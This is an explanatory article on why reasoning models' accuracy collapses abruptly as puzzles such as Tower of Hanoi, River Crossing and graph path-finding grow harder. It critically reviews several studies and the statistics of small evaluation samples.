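# Why reasoning models fail abruptly as the same kind of problem gets harder

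## What a performance cliff is

A performance cliff is a fall in an AI model's accuracy from high to near zero over a narrow range of problem size, while the problem's rules stay the same. For example, a model may solve a puzzle with six pieces almost every time but almost never solve it with nine, though the larger version differs only in needing more steps. The pattern drew wide debate in 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported such falls on four puzzles.

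### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by predicting one small piece of text, called a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A short common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word splits into several. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly the first time and incorrectly the second.

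A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes out before its answer. Writing the steps down helps because the model then predicts each step from text that includes the earlier ones. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, usually by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the kind of output that led to correct answers becomes more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Researchers measure the length of the chain of thought in thinking tokens, and they cap the total output for one problem with a token budget. Shojaee and colleagues set that budget at 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models.

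### Tower of Hanoi

Much of the evidence on performance cliffs comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and N disks of different sizes. The disks start on the left peg, stacked by size with the largest at the bottom, and the solver must move the whole stack to the right peg. The solver may move only one disk at a time, always the top disk on a peg, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one.

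With three disks the shortest solution takes seven moves. Disk 1 is the smallest, and each stack reads from bottom to top.

| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 2 1 | empty | empty |
| 1. Disk 1, left to right | 3 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2. Disk 2, left to middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3. Disk 1, right to middle | 3 | 2 1 | empty |
| 4. Disk 3, left to right | empty | 2 1 | 3 |
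| 5. Disk 1, middle to left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Disk 2, middle to right | 1 | empty | 3 2 |
| 7. Disk 1, left to right | empty | empty | 3 2 1 |

The fourth move shows why the number of moves grows so fast. The largest disk can reach the right peg only when every other disk is on the middle one. Solving N disks therefore means moving N − 1 disks to the middle peg, moving the largest, and then moving the N − 1 disks again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks need at least $2^N - 1$. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

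A task family is a set of problems with the same rules that differ only in size or another adjustable setting. Tower of Hanoi is one example. A configuration is a single version of the task, such as Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The difficulty parameter is the number that an experimenter increases to make the problem harder, which in Tower of Hanoi is the number of disks. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine families, including Rubik's Cube, where the parameter is the number of random turns used to scramble the cube.

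In some problem families, more than one thing changes as the problems get harder. In a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more, so a plot of accuracy against the number of pairs also reflects the change in boat size.

In both studies, a simulator runs the model's moves in order and checks that each is legal. For example, the named disk must be on top of its peg and must not land on a smaller disk. Scoring is all-or-nothing, so one illegal move fails the whole answer. Shojaee and colleagues accept solutions longer than the minimum if every move is legal and the stack ends up on the right peg. Their instructions for every Tower of Hanoi problem include the seven-move solution above, so success at three disks is weak evidence of anything beyond copying.

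### Where the fall lies and how steep it is

Suppose an experimenter gives a model the same task family at five disks, six disks and so on, many times at each size, and plots the share of correct answers against the number of disks. The result is an accuracy curve. Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the point on this curve where accuracy falls fastest. With $\lambda$ for the difficulty parameter and $\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)$ for accuracy, the threshold is

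$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda} \left| \frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)}{d\lambda} \right|,$$

the value of $\lambda$ at which the slope has its greatest absolute size. Disks come only in whole numbers, so in practice the slope is the difference between neighbouring points, and the threshold lies between the two sizes with the largest drop.

This definition locates a fall but gives no information about whether the fall is a cliff. Almost any curve that goes down has a steepest point somewhere. Take three imaginary models with these accuracies, in per cent:

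| Disks | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 95 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 | 15 | 2 |
| Model C | 95 | 80 | 65 | 48 | 33 | 18 | 5 |

Models A and B have cliffs of the same shape, three disks apart. Model C's threshold is between eight and nine disks, close to model A's, but it has no cliff because its accuracy falls steadily, by about fifteen points per disk across the whole range.

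A cliff's location and its steepness are separate properties, though people often confuse them. "Reasoning models fail at eight disks" describes the location, and it holds only for particular models at a particular date; the next generation may fail at eleven. Steepness is how suddenly the failure comes, and a better model can fail at a higher difficulty but just as suddenly. A cause that explains one property may therefore not explain the other.

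The central hypothesis of Utsho and colleagues is that a model with a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, and that abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. That inference is shaky, since a small constant chance of error at every step can also produce a steep curve when one error makes the whole answer wrong. In their summary of all models and tasks, they also use "threshold" in a second sense, to mean the highest level that each model solves reliably. This level need not be next to the steepest part of the drop. For model C, six disks may be the only size in the table that counts as reliably solved, while the steepest drop comes two disks later.

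### Why measured cliffs need care

An accuracy curve is an estimate from a limited number of tries. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the observed share of correct answers and $n$ the number of answers. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The procedure that builds such intervals captures the true rate about 95 times in 100.

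Shojaee and colleagues report 25 samples for each model and puzzle size. At an observed accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The interval is widest at this accuracy, so the estimates are least precise in the middle of the fall, where they determine the shape of the cliff.

The formula breaks down when the measured success rate is 0 or 1. If every answer is wrong, $\bar{s}$ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a point, as though ten failures had proved that success is impossible. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give an exact upper limit on how common a side effect could still be when none of the $n$ patients in a small trial had it. The limit is $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$, with $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95% confidence.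 The same limit applies to correct answers, so with ten samples and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

| Samples per point | Uncertainty at an observed 50% | Highest true rate compatible with zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 26% |
| 25 | ±20 points | 11% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 500 | ±4 points | 0.6% |

Chance can't explain a fall from 24 out of 25 at one size to 1 out of 25 at the next, but it can explain smaller falls. The difference between two points on the curve is more uncertain than either point alone. With 25 samples per point and accuracies near 50%, the uncertainty in the difference is about 28 percentage points either way, so a drop from 60% to 40% between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance. On a curve like model C's, noise this large could easily shift the apparent collapse threshold by several disks, or make a gradual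 decline look like a series of sudden drops.

The number of samples needed depends on the question, but 25 is on the low side. In the tests behind *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025), the measured accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 began to settle only between 250 and 500 samples. The same problem affects comparisons between models. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for such statistics, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

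At least one published score also does not match a sample of 25 answers. Shojaee and colleagues report an accuracy of 18.2% for DeepSeek-R1 on eight disks, but four correct answers out of 25 make 16% and five make 20%. Four out of 22 would fit, as would two out of 11. They discard responses that do not follow the requested format, which may explain the mismatch. If 22 answers remained, the interval around 18.2% would run from about 2% to 34%. Discarding responses also means that the curve covers only well-formed answers, so a model that garbles its format more often on long problems would look better than it is.

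What a set of samples measures depends on whether they come from one problem or several. Tower of Hanoi has one standard starting position per size, so 25 samples at eight disks measure how reliably the model solves a single problem under that wording. In a family such as graph colouring, an experimenter can draw many different graphs of the same size, and some will be harder than others. Five attempts at each of five graphs also make 25 answers, but these are not independent, since a model that fails a graph once will probably fail it again. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as separate draws. The proper method is to average the attempts on each graph and compute the standard error across the five averages. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard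 error.

Widely spaced test points can also make a gradual decline look like a cliff. Suppose a model's true accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% at size 10 to zero at size 30. An experimenter who tests only sizes 5, 10, 30 and 50 will measure 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, and the plot will show a sudden drop. Running more samples at those four sizes would not reveal the gradual decline, but testing sizes between 10 and 30 would. Utsho and colleagues, who sort each problem family into five or six levels of difficulty, acknowledge that finer steps could reveal gradual decline within what looks like a sudden collapse, and they leave the uncertainty of their thresholds for later work. The standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle can't be made harder in steps smaller than one disk, and going from seven disks to eight raises the minimum number of moves from 127 to 255.

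### Proposed causes

Researchers have offered six main explanations for the falls, and most of them already appear in the two puzzle studies.

- Errors multiply: even if the chance of a wrong step never changes, a longer solution has more places to go wrong, and a single wrong step fails the answer.
- The chance of a wrong step itself rises as the solution gets longer.
- The model's record of the current situation, such as which disk lies on top of which peg, drifts away from the true one, and the next move no longer fits.
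- Larger problems become harder to search, because each step offers more options or because the right option becomes recognisable only many steps later.
- The model stops too soon, either because it writes less working-out than the problem needs or because it reaches its token budget.
- The training data contained few or no problems of that size, and the methods that the model learned on smaller ones do not carry over.

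## The puzzle experiments

Shojaee and colleagues published their puzzle experiments in June 2025 and later revised the paper in response to critics. They chose puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. The models they tested scored lower on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. One possible reason is that the 2024 questions were in the training data. Experimenters can always make a puzzle larger than any version the model is likely to have seen.

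### The four puzzles

Tower of Hanoi is one of the four. Checker Jumping uses a single row of squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The two colours must change places. Red checkers move only to the right and blue ones only to the left. A checker either slides into the empty square next to it or jumps into it over one checker of the other colour. With two checkers of each colour the solution takes eight moves (the dot marks the empty square):

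RR·BB → R·RBB → RBR·B → RBRB· → RB·BR → ·BRBR → B·RBR → BBR·R → BB·RR

For N checkers of each colour the minimum is $(N+1)^2 - 1$ moves.

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds at most k people and can't travel empty. On either bank or in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Two pairs need five crossings in a two-person boat, and three pairs need 11.

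In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks and may move only the top block of a stack. The experimenters always split the N blocks between two stacks, left a third space empty and asked for one stack that interleaves the two. With four blocks, the shortest solution takes seven moves. The number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N in both River Crossing and Blocks World.

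The team tested five reasoning models, counting two effort settings of OpenAI's o3-mini separately: the two o3-mini versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output. For comparison, the team also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on. The models had to write out every move and could not run code. Each had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

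### Three regimes

To find out what the long chain of thought adds, Shojaee and colleagues compared each reasoning model with its plain counterpart at the same total number of tokens. A reasoning model uses far more tokens per attempt, so the plain model could make more attempts. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Averaged over the puzzles, the results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both scored zero, however many tokens they used. With a chain of thought, accuracy therefore still fell to zero, but at larger puzzle sizes.

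Accuracy typically declined for a while and then dropped sharply. The size at which it dropped differed greatly between puzzles.

| Puzzle | Minimum moves for size N | Where the reasoning models failed | Minimum moves there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^N - 1$ | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | roughly proportional to N | 3 pairs, two-person boat | 11 |
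| Blocks World | roughly proportional to N | from 4 blocks, zero by 30 (DeepSeek-R1) | 7 at 4 blocks |

Solution length alone does not determine where a model starts to fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had little practice with them. They warn against comparing difficulty across puzzles and use puzzle size, N, only to track a model's performance within one puzzle.

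The failure seems least abrupt in the Blocks World row. DeepSeek-R1 solved the seven-move puzzle in only 44.1% of attempts, so it was already unreliable at four blocks, though the paper puts its collapse at 30. The 44.1% is odd in the same way as the 18.2% for eight disks. It can't come from a sample of 25 answers or fewer, and the smallest sample that produces it is 34 answers with 15 right. The number of usable answers probably varied from point to point.

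Accuracy on River Crossing does fall abruptly, but a gradual decline was hardly possible. The instructions for every problem include a complete solution for two pairs, and the fall comes between that size and three pairs. Even with the solution in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails the two-pair puzzle in one published transcript. It rejects several legal first moves as violations, then settles on a plan that leaves one actor on the far bank with the wrong agent, and declares the plan correct.

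Three other findings bear on the causes. In failed answers to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 100. Making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token (temperature zero) did not prevent the abrupt drop in accuracy. The models also wrote less reasoning near the difficulty at which they began to fail.

### What the chains of thought contain

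Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought were visible, so the team could see where the right answer appeared. A program extracted every complete list of moves, ran each through the simulator and recorded its position in the text.

In Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, Claude often found a correct solution early and then wrote wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. With five to seven disks, correct solutions tended to come late, after wrong ones. From eight disks on, almost none of the solutions it wrote were correct. In the harder cases, the model often fixed on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of its tokens on it.

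At eight disks, the model usually did not find a correct answer, which is evidence against the simple explanation that it fails by finding the answer and then miscopying it into its final response.

The evidence for overthinking is less clear. In the two-disk transcript that the paper prints, Claude finds the three-move solution at once and then repeats it six times. But much of the repetition concerns a line in the prompt describing the goal, which, according to the transcript, lists disk 1 but omits disk 2, possibly because of a typo. If the line was garbled, some of the extra checking was a sensible response to a faulty prompt.

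### Supplying the algorithm

Finding a solution should take more work than carrying out a known one, so Shojaee and colleagues tested whether models were failing to find the method or failing to carry it out. They added pseudocode for the solution, a program outline in near-English, to the prompt and told the model to use it as a scratchpad. If the models had been failing because they could not find the method, they should then have solved larger puzzles, but in both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy collapsed at roughly the same size with or without the algorithm.

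How much this result shows depends on whether the pseudocode gave the model anything new, and for Tower of Hanoi it probably didn't. The recursive method is in many textbooks, and in the two-disk transcript Claude produces it unprompted and calls it the standard algorithm. The result still points to execution, because a model that can produce the method and still fails must be making mistakes in the steps.

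After critics raised the point about familiarity, the team added Checker Jumping, which models seem to know less well. But the Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a backtracking search, not a list of steps to copy out. The search tries each legal move for each checker, and when the board reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another. Carrying out this search in writing requires exploring the puzzle, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

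There is a real recipe, in which the colours take turns making runs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N − 1 moves, then three runs of N, then runs that shrink back down to 1. For two checkers of each colour the runs are 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, as in the sequence above, and for four they add up to the required 24 moves. If the models had failed with this recipe in the prompt, the case that they execute poorly would be much stronger. The Tower of Hanoi half of the experiment tests execution, but the Checker Jumping half tests both execution and search.

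### The River Crossing dispute

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised the objection that did most damage to the original paper. The first version tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-person boat. Those puzzles have no solution. For puzzles of this type mathematicians have worked out exactly which cases are possible: N pairs can cross in a boat of capacity k only if

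$$k \geq 4 \quad \text{or} \quad N \leq 2k - 1.$$

A two-person boat can therefore take at most three pairs across, and a three-person boat at most five. With six pairs, a model scores zero whatever it writes, even if it correctly states that the puzzle has no solution. Lawsen also says that the models lost marks for recognising the impossibility, but offers no River Crossing transcripts to support this. The objection does not depend on that claim, because zeros on impossible puzzles give no information about reasoning.

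In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. In their reply, they write that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" from six pairs on, where a four-person boat becomes the best choice, but they don't explicitly say that the larger puzzles were impossible. They then argue that their finding still holds after the correction, because most models already fail at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

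This is right on the narrow point. The curve reaches zero by three pairs, so the impossible cases at six pairs and above are not needed to show the failure. But removing them leaves at most four sizes on the curve, from two pairs to five.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the three-pair limit in the Apple test also applied to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reran the puzzle with nearly the same prompts, using only solvable cases with two to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people, and gave the model ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with the two-person boat, even with three pairs. It also reliably solved the 100-pair puzzle with a four-person boat, though ten successes in ten attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. It struggled with four and five pairs and a three-person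 boat, where it used the most tokens and succeeded least often.

The 100-pair result is poor evidence of planning. With four seats, two pairs can cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and the process repeats. Partners are never separated, so no rule can be broken, and N pairs need 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. The model only needs to find this short pattern and keep count. The result is still useful evidence that it can write a long answer without losing its place.

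That pattern does not work with a three-person boat. The boat cannot hold two pairs, so some partners have to separate, and each separation must leave both banks and the boat safe. Moving ten people in this boat was harder for Gemini than moving two hundred in a four-person boat. The number of pairs in River Crossing is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the boat size stays the same.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues argue that the hard cases are hard because they are at the limit of what can be solved. Five pairs is the most that a three-person boat can carry across, so few valid solutions exist and a small mistake ruins the plan. This is plausible, but they also say that puzzles with more than five pairs and the same boat have a broader set of solutions, when by their own rule those puzzles have none. Three pairs is likewise the most that a two-person boat can carry across, yet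 Gemini solved that case easily, perhaps because it is a classic puzzle with a published solution.

The failure at three pairs in Apple's River Crossing test fairly clearly reflected the models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since a different model from the same year did not fail there. On Tower of Hanoi, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed from about eight disks, close to the threshold in Apple's test, even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time. The comparison is approximate because they read Apple's values off the published plots.

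Lawsen also objected that long Tower of Hanoi answers approach the output limit, and the revised paper responds by dropping sizes above 12 disks. A less well-known objection concerns Blocks World. The prompt Lawsen quotes asks for the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator accepts any valid sequence. Finding a valid solution is easy, while finding a provably shortest one is, in general, computationally very hard. A model that took the prompt literally may have spent its effort on minimizing moves, which was not graded.

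The prompt in the revised paper lacks the word "minimum", and the reply to critics does not discuss the change. The prompt given to the models probably included it. In the two-disk Tower of Hanoi transcript, Claude second-guesses itself because the problem asked for the minimum sequence. The word matters most for Blocks World, where it could help explain why DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half the time on a seven-move problem.

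### Nine puzzles and newer models

When Utsho and colleagues published their study in April 2026, the models in the Apple test were more than a year old. The new study kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen Plus. It also expanded the set of puzzles to nine. Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing come from the Apple test. The other six are Boolean satisfiability (choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds), the Water Jug problem (measuring out an exact amount with two jugs and a tap), graph colouring, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and cryptarithmetic (solving a sum in which letters stand for digits).

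A program graded every answer. The team reports results by level, with level 1 the easiest, for eight of the nine puzzles. The ninth, cryptarithmetic, appears only in the averages.

| Puzzle | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | all models solve 1 and 2 | only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 survive level 4 |
| Water Jug | all solve 1 to 3 | only Gemini 3 Pro solves 4, and none solves 5 |
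| Boolean satisfiability | all solve 1 and 2 | most fail from 3, while GPT-5 Pro succeeds up to 6 |
| Checker Jumping | several fail from 2 | GPT-5 Pro lasts longest |
| Graph colouring | strong results on 1 to 3 | sharp decline at 4 and 5, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro best |
| River Crossing | many fail from 2 | only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stay stable |
| Rubik's Cube | all solve 1 to 3 | failures from 4, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solves 6 |
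| Sudoku | only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro solve 1 | none solves 2 or above |

GPT-5 Pro did best overall, answering about 80% of problems correctly across all puzzles and levels, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with just over 70%. But the ranking changes from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved the hardest logical formulas, though it failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, which DeepSeek V3.2 passed. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube, but it failed early on puzzles with many interlocking constraints. Each threshold therefore applies to one model on one puzzle, and using it to predict the threshold on another puzzle is risky.

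Average accuracy across models and puzzles fell most between levels 3 and 4. Utsho and colleagues interpret this drop and the individual results as evidence of abrupt collapse, but their data support that conclusion less strongly than they support the ranking of the models.

The most serious problem is that the paper does not report how many attempts each data point is based on. Its overview of failures labels each combination of model, puzzle and level as a pass, a fail or a collapse, which suggests that there may have been only one attempt. With a single attempt per level, measured accuracy is either 100% or zero, so the accuracy of any model that fails at all will seem to drop abruptly.

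The paper also doesn't tie its levels to puzzle sizes, so readers can't tell how many disks level 4 of Tower of Hanoi has. Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but without disk counts its results can't be used to line up the two scales. The paper defines level 5 partly as beyond the capacity of typical reasoning models. If the team chose problems partly because models were likely to fail them, a drop in performance near that level is no surprise.

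The levels also don't measure the same thing in different puzzles, although the team meant them to. Level 1 is supposed to check that the model understands the rules and the answer format. Four of the six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, failed it in Sudoku, while all six solved Rubik's Cube up to level 3. Either the easiest Sudoku was far too hard, or something in the prompt or the answer format caused the failures.

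The same gap affects River Crossing. The paper does not give the number of pairs and the boat size at each level, or mention the limit on what a three-person boat can carry, so a reader can't confirm that every level had a solution, which was the point of the earlier dispute. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro succeeded at every level, which suggests that the levels were solvable, but the paper should have confirmed this.

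The published checking program for Checker Jumping is looser than the puzzle's rules. A checker may jump only over one of the other colour, but the program requires only that the square in between is not empty, so it would also accept a jump over a checker of the same colour. This error can only raise scores, so it does not explain the early failures in that puzzle, but it does weaken the claim that every accepted solution was valid.

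In the study, "collapse" means both the steep part of an accuracy curve and an answer that the model did not finish or the program could not read. Collapses in the second sense made up nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's results and almost none of GPT-5 Pro's. Much of the reason for Kimi's low scores may therefore be unfinished or badly formatted answers rather than wrong moves.

### Later runs and moving thresholds

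Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) report the best-documented later run of Tower of Hanoi in *Lost in Context*. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on puzzles of 2 to 12 disks, with 30 problems per size. Those 11 sizes would give 330 problems, but their set has 270, so some sizes must be missing or have fewer than 30.

All six models still did worse as the number of disks rose. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 declined almost all of the hardest problems on the grounds that the answer would be too long. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely gave up, and about nine in ten of its failures were real attempts that contained mistakes.

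None of these studies ran the four Apple puzzles on a model from the second half of 2026, so changes are documented for only a few thresholds. The models in the Apple test failed River Crossing with three pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with it. In Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed a level that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, but the disk counts are missing, so the size of the change is unknown. The eight-disk figure still comes from models from the first half of 2025, and these experiments do not show how far current models get.

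GPT-5, a newer model, shows the same kind of fall on other puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on 21 puzzles at four levels of difficulty, with five problems per level. The table gives the number solved out of five for some of these puzzles.

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tents | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Keen | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dominosa | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
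| Pattern | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Galaxies | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Filling | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solo | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

On four of these puzzles, the score falls from five out of five to zero between one difficulty level and the next. With only five problems per level, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and a score of zero with a rate as high as 45%. The drops are unlikely to be pure chance, but their size is uncertain. With only four difficulty levels, they may also be more gradual than they look.

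Solo, a form of Sudoku, is the exception. GPT-5 failed all five easy problems but solved nine of the ten harder ones. Difficulty can't explain this, and a fault in the easy problems or their format is a more likely cause. In the study by Utsho and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro solved only the lowest level of Sudoku. GPT-5's success on the harder Solo problems makes it more likely that their set-up caused that failure.

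*Openhagen Worlds*, a set of tests published in November 2026, requires a model to discover a hidden fact by running experiments, such as which coin is counterfeit. One of the smaller models, labelled Flash, solved every group-testing problem at the first level, 96% at the second and 6% at the third. In a pilot run, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of 84 problems in the hardest tier, where Flash solved 32 and the benchmark's reference solver solved 79.

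The pilot used one problem per setting, so it can show that the newer model solves much harder problems but not how its accuracy falls as difficulty rises. The models also ran under different conditions. GPT-6.1 Sol ran at very high effort in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while Flash was capped at 16,384 tokens per call and hit that cap in 27% of its decisions. Some of the 46-point gap may therefore come from more room to think rather than a better model.

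## Graph and proof problems

Experimenters can raise the difficulty of graph problems in much smaller steps than with Tower of Hanoi. Studies of them have found both abrupt drops and gradual declines in accuracy, and some of the gradual declines are averages over problems that models fail at different sizes.

### Graphs, paths and lookahead

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with connections between some of them, called edges. In a directed graph, each edge runs one way only. A path is a series of edges that leads from one node to another. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, illustrate the problem with a graph of five edges:

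- 5 → 4 → 1
- 5 → 3 → 6
- 2 → 3

The task is to get from node 5 to node 6. Node 5 has two outgoing edges, to nodes 4 and 3. A breadth-first search extends every path by one step per round. The first round reaches 4 and 3, with no reason yet to prefer either. The second reaches 1 and 6. The path to 6 goes through 3, so the correct first step is 3.

Lookahead is the number of rounds of search a solver needs before it can know the correct next step, which here is two. More exactly, let $Q_l$ be the nodes that the search first reaches in round $l$, and let $R_v$ be the set of first steps that lead to node $v$. For a goal $g$, the lookahead is

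$$L = \min\Big\{\, l : g \in Q_l \ \text{ or } \bigcap_{v \in Q_l} R_v \neq \emptyset \,\Big\}.$$

The search stops when it finds the goal, or when every route still open begins with the same first step.

Because of the second condition, lookahead can be much smaller than distance. If node 4 led nowhere and the goal lay twenty steps beyond node 3, the lookahead would still be two, because the branch through 4 would have ended by the second round. In a chain graph, where each node leads to just one other, the lookahead is one whether the chain has 10 nodes or 1,000, because the solver only has to follow the edges.

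### An older test that reasoning models nearly solved

Rameshkumar and colleagues first ran their models on the hardest part of NLGraph, a 2023 benchmark, which contains 7,770 random graphs. They asked the models for a full path. OpenAI's o3-mini got 99% right and DeepSeek-R1 96%, while the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got 75% and 79%.

These graphs have at least 26 nodes, but they are so dense that the routes are short. In a random graph with $N$ nodes, where each possible edge exists with probability $p$, the average path length is about

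$$\frac{\ln N - \gamma}{\ln(pN)} + \frac{1}{2},$$

with $\gamma \approx 0.577$. For $N = 26$ and $p = 0.3$, the smallest values in the hard set, this gives about 1.8 edges. Lookahead can't exceed path length, so the expected lookahead is at most about 1.8 as well. Adding nodes at the same density makes the average route slightly shorter, so the number of nodes is a poor difficulty parameter here. The near-perfect scores are for searches that typically last one or two rounds.

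### Where longer searches fail

The team then built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD, which uses lookahead to set the difficulty. To make a problem with lookahead L and B branches, a program creates a correct path of L edges and adds B − 1 wrong branches of about the same length from the same start. It adds extra nodes wherever they don't change the lookahead, checks that only one route reaches the goal, and renumbers the nodes at random. The model receives a list of edges and must write out the whole path. Lookahead runs from 2 to 800, B is 2, 4, 8 or 16, and there are ten graphs for each combination.

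Every model's accuracy fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew. R1 (the May 2025 version) and o3-mini (January 2025) stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the non-reasoning models, but collapsed at roughly 100 to 200, sooner when there were more branches. Because of the cost, the team ran the larger o3 (April 2025) only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

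The drop between 100 and 200 is abrupt because it spans only one doubling, much as going from seven disks to eight in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves required. With ten graphs per point, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

The graph and the path both grow with lookahead along this curve. A graph with lookahead L and B branches has more than B × L nodes, so at a lookahead of 100 the model reads more than 200 nodes with two branches and more than 1,600 with sixteen. The earlier collapse with more branches could come from the wider choice at the start or from the longer list of edges, and the experiment does not separate the two.

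### Proofs and the guessing floor

The proof-planning half of DeepRD turns the same graphs into proof problems. Each node becomes an invented adjective and each edge a rule, such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi." The model is told that Fae is inesam and must prove that Fae is detmi, but it only has to name the next step.

The reasoning models collapsed sooner on the proof problems than on the graph problems, at lookaheads of roughly 16 to 32, even though naming one step should be easier than writing a whole path. The proof problems may be harder to reason about, but they are also much longer, since each edge takes a sentence instead of a pair of numbers. The wording, length and required answer all change at once, so the earlier collapse can't be attributed to any one of them.

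Accuracy on these problems levels off at about 1/B, where B is the number of branches, which is what a model would score by picking a branch at random. That is one half with two branches and one quarter with four. A score of 50% with two branches is therefore a complete failure, whereas in the path-finding task it would mean that the model solved half the problems. The full o3 also scored at about the guessing rate at lookaheads of 300 and 512. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy, but its answers averaged fewer than ten tokens, and Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect that it was guessing more often than the other models.

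### Chains and skipped edges

Chain graphs require no search because they have only one path, so a model can't fail on them by choosing the wrong branch. On chains of 2 to 1,536 steps, all models did better than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still dropped quickly once the chains became long.

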